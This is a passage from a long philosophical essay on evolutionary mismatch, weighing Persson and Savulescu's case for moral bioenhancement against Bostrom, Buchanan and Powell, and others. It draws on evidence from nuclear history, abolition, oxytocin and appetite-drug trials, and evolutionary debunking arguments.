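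The formula also doesn't allow for states reacting to one another. The United States used nuclear weapons when no other country had any, and fear of retaliation may have restrained it later. If so, the arrival of a second nuclear power made the first less likely to attack.

The chance per actor, p, also need not stay the same as the number of actors, n, grows. More than a billion people drive. If ten of them a year deliberately drove into crowds, the chance per driver would be below 1 in 100 million. A million actors with a chance of 1 in 100 million each would produce a yearly risk of 1%. Persson and Savulescu themselves point out that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them. The total risk would stay level if better safeguards reduced p as fast as n grew. But safeguards against a weapon that could kill millions would have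 to be far more reliable than those against murderous drivers, because society can survive an occasional failure to stop a driver. People who got such a weapon later might also be less carefully vetted than the first.

The formula is the same whether p comes from hatred, tribal loyalty or a faulty sensor. It therefore supports concern about the spread of destructive power, but it isn't evidence that evolved psychology is to blame for the danger.

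### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom attributes the danger mainly to what technology makes possible and how weakly the world governs it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have the usual wide range of human motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

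He illustrates the hypothesis with imaginary cases:

- **Easy nukes.** If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people with unusual motives would destroy many cities. Real bombs require material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom considers lucky.
- **Safe first strike.** If the side that attacked first could escape retaliation, two governments that both wanted peace might each attack out of fear of the other.
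- **Worse global warming.** If the climate were far more sensitive to emissions, ordinary people seeking money and convenience could devastate civilisation together.

He also allows for accidents. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, a mistake that kinder scientists could also have made.

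Bostrom considers motives but thinks that improving them would do little about easy nukes. The formula for many actors gives a similar result. Halving p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 halves the yearly risk if there are a thousand actors, but if there are a million, the risk only falls from nearly 100% to 99.3%.

He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how deadly a new weapon would be. Suppose one attacker might kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, a range of about thirteen doublings, with each doubling equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if the total damage would otherwise have been less than twice the threshold for devastation. That covers roughly one doubling in thirteen, or about 8%.

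Motives matter more when only a few states have the power to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that feel about each other as Finland and Sweden do. So Bostrom disagrees with Persson and Savulescu least about war between great powers and most about weapons that anyone could make.

Bostrom looks to much stronger policing and global governance for a general solution, though he leaves most objections to them aside. *Book review*, on Kaj Sotala's website, notes that Persson and Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future*, would also give up privacy to stop terrorists with such weapons. It criticises them for neglecting the harm that constant observation could do to harmless people. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this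 way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question.

### Incentives, institutions and the nature of technology

The case of a safe first strike suggests a broader objection to Persson and Savulescu, that incentives can explain these failures without evolution. Suppose 100 herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 10 units but does 20 units of damage, spread equally among them. The owner bears only 0.2 units of the damage, so he gains 9.8 by adding a cow. If everyone adds one, each herder gains 10 and loses 20. Companies run by computer solely for profit would do the same.

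Savulescu and Persson use the same story of the herders, and could reply that evolution explains why people look after themselves first and trust strangers too little to restrain themselves. They expect cooperation to be harder in larger groups, where members know each other less and can't easily spot a cheat. Part of this is supported by the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who described a Swiss village, Törbel, where a rule of 1517 let each owner send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The villagers knew one another and could check that the rule was kept by counting the cows.

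But cooperation has also worked on a global scale. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few firms made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes, which made agreement much easier than it is on fossil fuels. Britain has roughly halved the emissions within its borders since 1990, while world emissions of carbon dioxide have risen by more than half. An evolved bias that everyone shares may explain why cooperation takes so much effort, but it can't explain these differences, which seem to depend on costs and institutions.

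Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, objects that the ecological crisis is more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who saw modern technology as a process with its own momentum, in which inventions create new wants and new problems of the kind Yong and Kanazawa describe. On this view, it is a mistake to treat technology as a set of neutral tools that good people would use well. Coyne says, for example, that the likelihood of nuclear war depends on the military systems that surround the weapons. He also says he rarely sees the damage his consumption does, because factories pollute elsewhere and his rubbish goes to a remote landfill.

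Persson and Savulescu could accept that last point, since they too think people neglect distant harm. They could add that people build the systems and could choose to change them. But someone with better motives may still have to drive to work if there is no bus. Coyne's objection is most convincing here, because it identifies harm that would continue for years even if everyone became much more considerate tomorrow.

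### What do eighty-one years without nuclear war show?

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although the superpowers built about 70,000 warheads between them. That might suggest that human morality, or at least caution, can cope with enormous power. Savulescu and Persson list loss aversion among the dispositions that leave people open to new risks, but it may have helped prevent nuclear war, because a leader who hates losses has good reason to avoid a war that could destroy his capital.

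Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack is too short a record to prove that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been less than 2%, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 44%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. We can't tell from the record which of these lower figures is closer to the truth, and even 1% a year adds up to a 63% risk over a century.

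In one near-miss, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

If there had been ten such incidents, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been 35%. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would have been 90%. Historians can count the incidents but cannot reliably measure how close each one came to war. Bostrom says that scholars still disagree about this, and that some think the world needed a good deal of luck.

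Petrov's case is better evidence of danger than of unfit moral psychology, because the error came from a machine and a man with ordinary human dispositions caught it. Changes in weapons could also make war less likely without any change in people. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could be reasonably sure of retaliating after a surprise attack, partly because its missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely credit this ability to retaliate with making the Cold War more stable, because each side had less to gain by firing first.

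## How fixed are evolved dispositions, and what can correct them?

Missile submarines made nuclear war less likely without changing how anyone felt about foreigners. Supporters of moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen moral motivation, doubt that such external changes will be enough. They think the dispositions behind the danger are "hard-wired". Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "hard-wired".

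### Three meanings of "hard-wired"

People call a trait hard-wired if it is present at birth, if it develops in nearly all environments, or if it resists learning. These properties often occur separately:

- Newborn babies turn their heads towards a touch on the cheek, which helps them find the nipple, but they lose this reflex within months.
- Nobody is born with a full set of adult teeth, yet the teeth grow in almost any environment.
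- A native accent depends entirely on where a child grows up, but few adults ever lose theirs completely.

A genetic cause doesn't make a trait fixed. Children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria suffer severe brain damage on an ordinary diet, but a special diet from birth largely prevents it. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell similarly argue that even a moral disposition that is an adaptation may be universal only because everyone has so far grown up in similar conditions.

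The general argument about mismatch requires only that people still have the old rule and that the rule changes more slowly than technology does, so it doesn't depend on any of these properties in a strong form. Even learned customs can lag in this way. Buchanan and Powell mention the honour culture of the American South, which has long outlasted the conditions it came from. Herders brought it from places where a man had to answer theft with violence because there were no police.

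The case for moral bioenhancement requires much more, because drugs would be unnecessary if education, law or better living conditions could change the dispositions enough or stop them doing harm. In their 2017 reply to critics, *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu define hard-wired traits as genetically based ones that appear "in normal social conditions". This definition is close to the second meaning, but their conclusion depends on the third.

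A disposition may be easy to shape in a child but almost impossible to change in an adult. A reform that works only on children could take a generation even if it succeeds completely, which is a serious drawback if the danger is near.

### Criticisms of evolutionary psychology

Researchers often know little about the conditions in which a disposition evolved. Humans are equally closely related to chimpanzees, whose groups sometimes raid and kill their neighbours, and to bonobos, whose neighbouring groups live fairly peacefully. Either species might be the better guide to our common ancestor. Buchanan and Powell favour the chimpanzee because bonobos probably became peaceful after the two species separated. Bonobos have small teeth, short faces and other features that also appear when breeders select animals for tameness. This inference is reasonable, but the common ancestor lived more than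 five million years ago, and human groups could have changed a great deal since then.

Critics also complain that evolutionary histories are easy to invent and hard to test. Defenders reply that a good hypothesis about the past predicts something unknown about the present, as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides's hypothesis did about the signs people use to recognise siblings. Some predictions have failed. Several early studies, many of them small, reported that women prefer more masculine faces at the fertile time of their cycle, and some researchers explained this as a rule for choosing fathers with good genes. In 2018 Benedict Jones and colleagues followed 584 women and found no convincing evidence of the pattern. Such hypotheses can therefore be tested, but a published confirmation may be weak evidence until someone has repeated it with a large sample.

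The philosopher Subrena Smith raised a harder problem in 2020. Even a successful prediction doesn't show that a mechanism in living people descends from an ancestral one that did the same job, because ordinary learning might produce the same behaviour. Defenders usually answer by combining several kinds of evidence. Bias towards one's own group, for instance, appears early in childhood and in very different cultures. This makes an evolved basis likely but doesn't show which ancestral problem the bias solved.

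Selection has also continued since the Pleistocene. About a third of human adults now make lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, because herding peoples evolved gene variants that keep the body producing it after weaning. These variants spread slowly compared with technological change. Richard Evershed and colleagues reported in 2022 that Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the main European variant became common, around 1000 BC.

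Even very strong selection takes many generations to make a rare variant common. Suppose each copy of a variant leaves 5% more copies in the next generation than the alternative does. The variant would need about 94 generations, or 2,350 years at 25 years per generation, to rise from 1% to 50% of copies. In the ten generations since industry began, it would have risen from 1% to 1.6%.

Traits that depend on many genes can shift faster, because much of the genetic variation already exists. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, cites preliminary evidence that recent selection has affected genes linked to social behaviour. The objection is therefore somewhat plausible for the 12,000 years since farming began, but very weak for the three generations since nuclear weapons were invented.

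Buchanan and Powell think much of this history is irrelevant to whether people can change, because if researchers fully understood how a disposition develops and works today, they would learn nothing more about how alterable it is by studying its origin. Fabiano replies that knowing the origin still helps to predict the long-term effects of altering the disposition. For example, a doctor might switch off a part of the immune system that looks useless, unaware that it evolved against a pathogen that is now dormant. This is a good reason for caution, and it applies to Fabiano's own proposal to alter people's moral traits at least as much as to social reform.

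### A flexible response to threat

Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. This armour slows them down and takes energy to build, so a flea does better without it where there are no predators. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic.

Buchanan and Powell think that exclusive morality, which gives outsiders little or no moral standing, develops in much the same way. They had already proposed in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016) that people acquire it if they detect signs of danger from other groups as they grow up. These signs include infectious disease, competition for scarce resources and violence. Stories about outsiders also count as signs, so a leader can trigger the response with propaganda when there is no real threat.

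Buchanan and Powell reason that foragers sometimes gained from outsiders through trade, marriage and alliances, and at other times had to fight them, so groups that could adjust would have done better than groups that were always hostile. If they are right, inclusive morality is what they call a luxury good. It spreads widely only where people are safe and fairly prosperous, and they can lose it when conditions get worse.

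Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found in 2010 that people in societies with more market trade tended to make fairer offers. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill reported in 2012 that people favour their own group more in places with more infectious disease. But places with a lot of disease also tend to have weak governments. When Daniel Hruschka and Henrich compared the two explanations in 2013, the quality of government predicted favouritism better than disease did. That result still fits the broader idea that people care about fewer others when their lives are less secure.

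Treatment of strangers varies a great deal between societies, but this doesn't show that a developmental switch like the water flea's is responsible. Buchanan and Powell admit that nobody knows the developmental pathway. Their argument that dispositions aren't rigid requires only that people are flexible, whether or not flexibility is an adaptation. They also concede that favouritism toward insiders varies less with circumstances than hostility to outsiders does, so safety may do more to prevent massacres than to make people generous to foreigners.

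### A test: the abolition of slavery

Persson and Savulescu suspect that much inclusive morality is a façade, since countries declare noble principles and then ignore them. Buchanan and Powell's best answer is Britain's campaign against slavery, because it was so expensive. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most costly international moral effort in modern history. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades.

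About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mainly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at about 1.8% of national income a year. Most of this was business that Britain gave up, such as supplying slave traders and exporting to the West Indies, so the estimate depends on how much of that business Britain would otherwise have done. Naval, legal and diplomatic costs came to only 0.05%. Even so, the commitment didn't fade quickly. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post on new research by economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, describes a naval campaign that began modestly and grew over the following decades.

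Britain in 1807 was richer than it had ever been, with widespread literacy and a fairly free press, as the luxury-good idea would predict. But it was also in the middle of a long war against Napoleon. *Fifty years later*, a collection of essays from the Dutch research institute KITLV, examines why the Netherlands, a pioneer of capitalism, never produced a major anti-slavery movement and kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. Prosperity was clearly not enough by itself. This doesn't contradict Buchanan and Powell, who claim only that favourable conditions are necessary, but it makes their claim harder to test, because a rich country that does nothing about slavery doesn't count against it.

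The motives of the abolitionists fit less well. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the people who acted were mainly Protestants from outside the Church of England. The three largest of these Protestant denominations made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807. They saw slavery as one part of a national corruption for which God would punish England. They succeeded because the main parties were closely matched at several points and needed their support. On this account, political institutions gave influence to a minority with partly parochial concerns, which then achieved what general sympathy had not.

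Fabiano objects that abolition was slow and bloody even where it succeeded. Slavers still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, and the United States ended slavery only after a civil war. He suggests that a technology that made slave owners see slaves as their equals might have prevented that war. It might have, but only if the owners had agreed to use it, and they had strong financial reasons to refuse.

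### The case for moral bioenhancement

In their 2017 reply, Persson and Savulescu identify biases that the water-flea model doesn't explain. Nepotism thrives in palaces and rich countries, where nobody is starving or under attack. They point out that the highest status and the greatest power are always scarce, so families compete for them however safe they are. The bias towards the near future operates even when only people's own interests are at stake, so it can't be a response to threatening outsiders. Many people also respond more strongly to one visible victim than to a million described in a report.

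They also ask who would introduce the institutions their critics recommend. International agreements on climate change and poverty have been available for decades, but voters in rich democracies rarely elect governments that would make them pay much for the benefit of foreigners or future generations. If so, voters' motives have to change before the institutions can.

Buchanan and Powell reply that markets, liability laws and constitutions already make people take some account of the future, and that many organisations have rules that reduce nepotism. They also argue that the political objection applies to moral drugs. A drug that prevented wars would have to reach autocracies and terrorist groups quickly, which would take more international cooperation than the world has now. The drug therefore couldn't be distributed if culture is too weak to produce that cooperation.

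The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Persson and Savulescu call their proposal "cautious" and regard biomedical treatment as probably indispensable, though not necessarily the most important means. They accept that no treatment exists for many of the biases they list and that there may never be one. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to research. The remaining dispute is about priorities, and it depends on whether any laboratory research looks promising.

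### Oxytocin and other drugs

For some years the most promising candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men inhale either oxytocin or a placebo, then decide how much money to entrust to a stranger. Of the 29 men who inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who inhaled the placebo.

Later researchers had trouble repeating this result. Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough reviewed the attempts in 2015 and found that the combined effect was not reliably different from zero. The following year, Anthony Lane and colleagues pooled the published and unpublished oxytocin studies from their own laboratory and found no reliable average effect. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original experiment, published a preregistered replication with 677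 participants. They found that oxytocin did not increase trust overall.

Critics of bioenhancement often cite a 2010 report by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues that oxytocin made men favour their own group more and defend it more readily against a rival. Buchanan and Powell take this as evidence that altruism and parochialism share a biological cause, so a drug might strengthen both. But De Dreu's experiments were also small and used the same kind of spray, so they deserve the same doubt. The safest conclusion is that inhaled oxytocin has no dependable effect, good or bad, on how people treat strangers.

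In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made healthy volunteers give up more money to spare themselves or a stranger from electric shocks. A stronger aversion to causing pain might restrain a violent person, but it would probably do little to prevent harm as diffuse as climate change.

### Old rules that work in new settings

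Trying to correct every old or simple rule would be a mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a rule and the environment in which someone uses it. He argues that a rule that ignores most of the available information can beat a complex calculation if the environment is uncertain enough.

Investors, for example, can use financial theory to choose the mix of assets with the best balance of return and risk. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of doing this with dividing the money equally among the available assets. Across seven sets of data, none of the 14 did consistently better than equal division.

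The complex methods depend on estimates, and errors in those estimates lead to bad portfolios. With 25 assets, the standard method requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, a total of 350 numbers. Equal division requires no estimates, so it avoids these errors, but it also can't take advantage of real differences between assets. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

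Mark Kritzman and colleagues objected in 2010 that the comparison was unfair because it relied on short stretches of past returns that no sensible investor would use as forecasts. Equal division can also go wrong when someone else chooses the options. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler showed in 2001 that many employees spread their pension savings across the funds their employer offers, so those offered more share funds put more into shares.

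People and many other animals intercept moving targets by keeping them at a constant visual angle, a rule that is more plausibly evolved than dividing money equally among funds. Pilots use a similar rule to predict a miss. If a runway keeps rising in the windscreen of a gliding aircraft, the aircraft won't reach it. The rule works at speeds and heights our ancestors never experienced, because the geometry hasn't changed and nobody profits by distorting it. Sweetness is a less reliable guide to food in a supermarket, where its link to nutrition has changed and sellers profit by distorting it.

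### Where a corrective acts

When a rule fails, people can change the cue that sets it off, restrict or discourage the choice it leads to, limit the harm that follows, or weaken the drive itself.

| Point of intervention | Eating | Favouring relatives and following leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Warning labels; no cartoon characters on packets | Job applications without names |
| Choice | Taxes on sugary drinks | Bans on appointing relatives; audits |
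| Consequences | Limits on trans fats | Term limits; courts and legislatures that can block a leader |
| Drive | Appetite drugs | No reliable treatment |

In 2016, Chile tried to change the cue by requiring black warning labels on foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories and restricting their marketing to children. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues found that households then bought about 24% fewer calories from these foods than expected. Total calories purchased fell by only about 3.5%, because households bought more of other foods.

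Much of the effect of Britain's levy on sugary drinks, which began in 2018, came from manufacturers changing their recipes to avoid it. Peter Scarborough and colleagues estimated that 15% of drinks were above the sugar threshold by early 2019, compared with 49% if there had been no levy. Shoppers could therefore keep choosing sweet drinks and get less sugar. Denmark's limit on trans fats, introduced in 2003, required even less of the public, since Danes had no need to change their tastes or habits. Brandon Restrepo and Matthias Rieger estimated that it prevented about 14 deaths from heart disease and stroke per 100,000 people a year.

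Rules against nepotism are easier to evade, since officials want to avoid them. American federal law forbids officials from appointing relatives as distant as first cousins, but the Colombian officials Riaño studied mostly helped relatives that auditors didn't check. Stronger checks have some effect. Brazil chose municipalities for audit by lottery, and Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%.

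Limits on office reduce the damage done when leaders are bad and followers are too loyal. But term limits can also remove the incentive to behave well in order to win re-election. Ferraz and Finan reported in 2011 that Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their final term. A term limit protects people against a ruler who would never leave, but it may make that ruler's last few years in office worse.

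### Appetite drugs

GLP-1 drugs are the clearest case of a treatment that acts on an evolved drive. They imitate a gut hormone released after eating, and they act on the brain and slow the emptying of the stomach. In a 2017 trial by John Blundell and colleagues, people taking the GLP-1 drug semaglutide ate 24% less when they could eat as much as they liked. They also had fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty foods. In effect, the drugs strengthen the stopping rule for eating, which soft, energy-dense food delays.

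These drugs have much larger effects than any label or tax. In a 2025 trial, Louis Aronne and colleagues compared two of them in 751 adults with obesity. After 72 weeks, people taking tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, had lost an average of 20.2% of their weight, compared with 13.7% for semaglutide. Most of these drugs are injected, but orforglipron is a daily pill. In another 2025 trial, by Sean Wharton and colleagues, its highest dose produced a loss of 11.2%, compared with 2.1% for a placebo.

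The drugs may even be lowering the national obesity rate. In Gallup's surveys, adult obesity in the United States fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while use of the injections for weight loss more than doubled between early 2024 and 2025. The obesity figures are based on self-reported height and weight, and the timing doesn't prove that the drugs caused the fall.

The effect lasts only as long as the treatment. Sam West and colleagues combined 37 studies and reported in 2026 that people who stopped taking various weight-loss drugs regained about 0.4 kg a month. At that rate, they would return to their original weight in less than two years. The drugs suppress the drive to eat without resetting it, and patients still have the same food supply around them. The drugs also cause nausea and other digestive problems in many people, and their price has kept many others from taking them.

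Drugs that reduce hunger, such as semaglutide, may influence other appetites too. In a nine-week trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, though they didn't drink on significantly fewer days. A drug that weakens several desires at once might help people with addictions, but might also dull desires they would prefer to keep.

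In their 2017 reply, Persson and Savulescu compared moral biases to the craving for sugary and fatty food, and correctly predicted that biomedical treatment would probably work for the craving. But researchers developing appetite drugs could start from a known hormone and measure their progress by weighing patients. Nobody has found a comparable signal for partiality, or an agreed way of measuring whether someone has the right amount of it. People who take appetite drugs also get most of the benefit themselves, whereas an official who took a drug to become impartial would lose the chance to do favours for his family, and the gains would go to taxpayers he has never met.

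## By what standard do evolved rules fail?

Two people could agree about everything that a drug for making officials impartial would do and still disagree about whether it corrects a failure, because they judge by different standards. Arguments about evolved rules use at least four:

- **Inclusive fitness:** whether the rule helps to pass on the follower's genes.
- **Wellbeing:** whether the follower's life goes better.
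- **Considered aims:** whether the follower gets what he or she would want after thinking it over and knowing the facts.
- **Morality:** whether following the rule is right, given its effects on everyone.

Researchers who study mismatch usually start with fitness as their standard. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, a psychology article, calls the results of a mental mechanism "maladaptive" when they no longer improve people's chances of surviving or reproducing. In ordinary English, "maladaptive" sounds like "bad for people", which is a different claim. Fitness and wellbeing can diverge even when the environment hasn't changed. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, a review of evolutionary medicine, explains that selection produces bodies that are good enough for reproduction but not the best for long-term health.

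### Four rules, four standards

Overeating usually makes people less healthy, and it often defeats their aims. In a national survey from 2013 to 2016, about half of American adults said they had tried to lose weight in the past year. The effect on reproductive fitness is less clear than Yudkowsky's example of the chocolate eater suggests, because much of the harm comes after people have had their children. Sean Byars and colleagues reported in 2010 that heavier women in Framingham, Massachusetts, tended to have slightly more children, though pregnancy can itself cause weight gain.

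Contraception has the opposite pattern. Selection favoured sexual desire because sex led to children, but contraception lets couples satisfy that desire without having them. A woman who chooses to raise two children when she could have raised six passes on far fewer copies of her genes, but she may be healthier and have the family she wanted. The Catholic Church teaches that artificial contraception is wrong, though many Catholics disagree.

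The official who gives his brother a building contract does well by Hamilton's rule, however much the strangers lose. He may also enjoy his family's gratitude. Giving the contract serves his considered aims if he thinks that helping family comes first, as some people do, but not if he is like some of the business owners in Zambia, who evidently hired relatives against their better judgement. The contract is hard to defend morally.

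An hour in Milgram's laboratory probably didn't change how many descendants his volunteers had. Many sweated and trembled, but about 84% of those who answered his later survey said they were glad to have taken part. Some protested but kept pressing the switches, acting against what they thought was right at the time. Others may have believed that the science justified the shocks. A volunteer who thought the shocks were real did something most people would call wrong.

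| | Inclusive fitness | Wellbeing | Considered aims | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeating | Unclear | Usually fails | Often fails | Mostly not a moral question |
| Sex with contraception | Fails | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Disputed |
| Public contract for a brother | Succeeds if nobody punishes it | Often succeeds | Varies | Fails |
| Giving shocks on orders | Probably no effect | Distress, usually brief | Varies | Fails |

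The general argument is that people who follow old rules in new conditions get worse results, and the table shows why that claim needs a standard for "worse." Yong and colleagues count both obesity and very low birth rates as suspected mismatches. Obesity is bad for the people who have it, but a low birth rate may mean either that people are having the families they want or that they can't afford the children they would like. Birth rates alone don't show which is true. In surveys, people in many rich countries say they want more children than they end up having.

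### Has industrial life lowered human fitness?

In *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, Longman and Shaw (2025) apply the fitness standard to industrial life as a whole. They define fitness as the ability to survive and reproduce, and they think the evidence suggests that industrial life reduces it. They present mismatch as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

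Too few generations have passed since industry began for them to expect clear genetic evidence. They look instead at four functions on which survival and reproduction depend:

- **Reproduction.** Average sperm concentration fell by 51.6% between 1973 and 2018.
- **Immunity.** In a study of 345,143 Dutch residents, people in neighbourhoods with less greenery had more infections of several kinds.
- **Thinking.** People did worse on tests of attention and memory after walking for 50 to 55 minutes through a city centre than after a similar walk in a forest.
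- **Physical ability.** Children in cities tend to have less strength and endurance than children in the countryside.

The quality of this evidence varies. Longman and Shaw link the fall in sperm concentration to air pollution, but Hagai Levine and colleagues, who calculated the fall, did not test its cause. A finding that forest air strengthens some immune cells came from a study of only 12 people. People who live near parks tend to be richer, and the many studies that adjust for income may not remove its influence completely. A poor test result after a walk through traffic doesn't show that anyone will have fewer children.

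Population growth seems to contradict the idea that evolved rules fail. The population has risen from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, an average increase of about 26% per 25-year generation. If there were five million people when farming began, growth between then and 1800 averaged only about 1% per generation. Growth sped up mainly because far fewer children die. Before industry, roughly half of children died before adulthood, whereas today fewer than one in twenty die before the age of five.

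Longman and Shaw accept that industrialisation has brought great benefits. They could reply that vaccines and clean water have outweighed the effects of pollution without removing them. That is plausible, but it supports only the claim that some features of industrial life impair survival and reproduction, not that industrial life as a whole has done so.

Longman and Shaw define fitness as an ability, so a low birth rate is evidence of reduced fitness in their sense only to the extent that people are trying to have children and failing. A couple who want one child and have one may be able to have five. Two thirds of the world's people live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. In South Korea they have fewer than one each on average, so without immigration each generation will be less than half the size of the last. But Longman and Shaw acknowledge that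 people have fewer children partly because of contraception, women's education and careers, and changing social norms.

### What an evolutionary origin can show

Selection probably helped produce both the urge to comfort a crying child and the urge to hit back at an insult. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit or justify an urge, it would do the same for both. To approve of only one, we have to appeal to what the urges do or whether we have reason to value them.

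Overeating is the easier case because we can usually judge it by the eater's own goals. A man who wants to avoid diabetes but overeats until he develops it has failed by his own standard. We can judge this without a moral theory or an explanation of where his appetite came from. The evolutionary explanation may help him understand why willpower is not enough, but it isn't his reason for wanting to eat less.

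Many people would take a pill that made them want less cake, but few parents would take one that made them care no more about their own children than about anyone else's. Parents approve of this partiality when they reflect on it, so the fact that it evolved doesn't show that it defeats their aims. They may still accept limits on it. A mother can think it right to read to her own child at bedtime but wrong to give that child a public job, and an official who shares her view fails by his own standard if he hires his own child.

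Evolutionary debunking arguments go further and try to show that the approval itself lacks support. SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, a set of teaching notes, lists the premises these arguments require. They are that some process explains why people hold a belief, that this process doesn't track the truth, meaning it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and that beliefs produced this way are unjustified. Explaining a belief's origin therefore doesn't undermine it unless someone also shows that the process was unreliable.

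Dale and Saad explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, you should stop relying on the belief, but you shouldn't conclude that it is false. One species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia. A debunking argument against loyalty to kin would similarly leave open whether people do owe more to their families.

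### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The most influential of these arguments is against moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone values or would value after reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgements found in nearly all cultures, such as that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that people should return favours. People who felt the opposite would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, Street thinks we would probably judge the killing of children very differently.

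In her account, selection shaped simple tendencies that other animals may share, such as feeling drawn to feed one's young. She doesn't claim that people inherit moral judgements, only that these tendencies influenced the judgements people later learned to put into words. People can notice such a tendency in themselves and reject it, but they would have ended up with different values if they had started with different tendencies.

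A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth, and Street thinks both available answers fail.

If the evolutionary forces that shaped people's values have no relation to what is truly valuable, people who trust those values could be right only by luck, like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides set their course. Reasoning may not fix this, because, as Street points out, people can test a value only against their other values and the facts. If selection distorted most of the values they began with, they would be checking one distorted value against another.

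If our evolved values are related to moral truths, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who could recognise those truths had more surviving children. Street finds this a much worse scientific explanation than a simpler one that doesn't involve moral truths. Parents who felt they had to protect their children kept more of them alive, whether or not the feeling was correct.

Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable depends on what people value. If she is right, morality is less independent of considered aims than it appears in the table, because both depend on which values survive reflection. A loyalty that most people endorse after careful thought, such as loyalty to their children, would then be fairly secure, and its evolutionary origin would not count against it.

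Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, questions the path from inherited tendencies to moral beliefs. His main example is incest. The aversion found among the kibbutz children applies to people who grew up together, but the taboo forbids sex with siblings, wherever they grew up. The aversion also concerns only a person's own behaviour, whereas the taboo applies to everybody. Explaining the aversion is therefore not enough to explain the taboo. Cofnas thinks that groups enforced rules that served their members' interests, and that inherited desires influenced those interests. On this account, selection influences moral beliefs more loosely than Street suggests, but this doesn't rescue realism, which Cofnas, like Street, rejects.

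### Singer and Greene on moral intuitions

Other philosophers use evolution to argue against some moral beliefs but keep the rest. Their favourite example is a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to pull a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. Far fewer think it acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. In a 2009 study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor.

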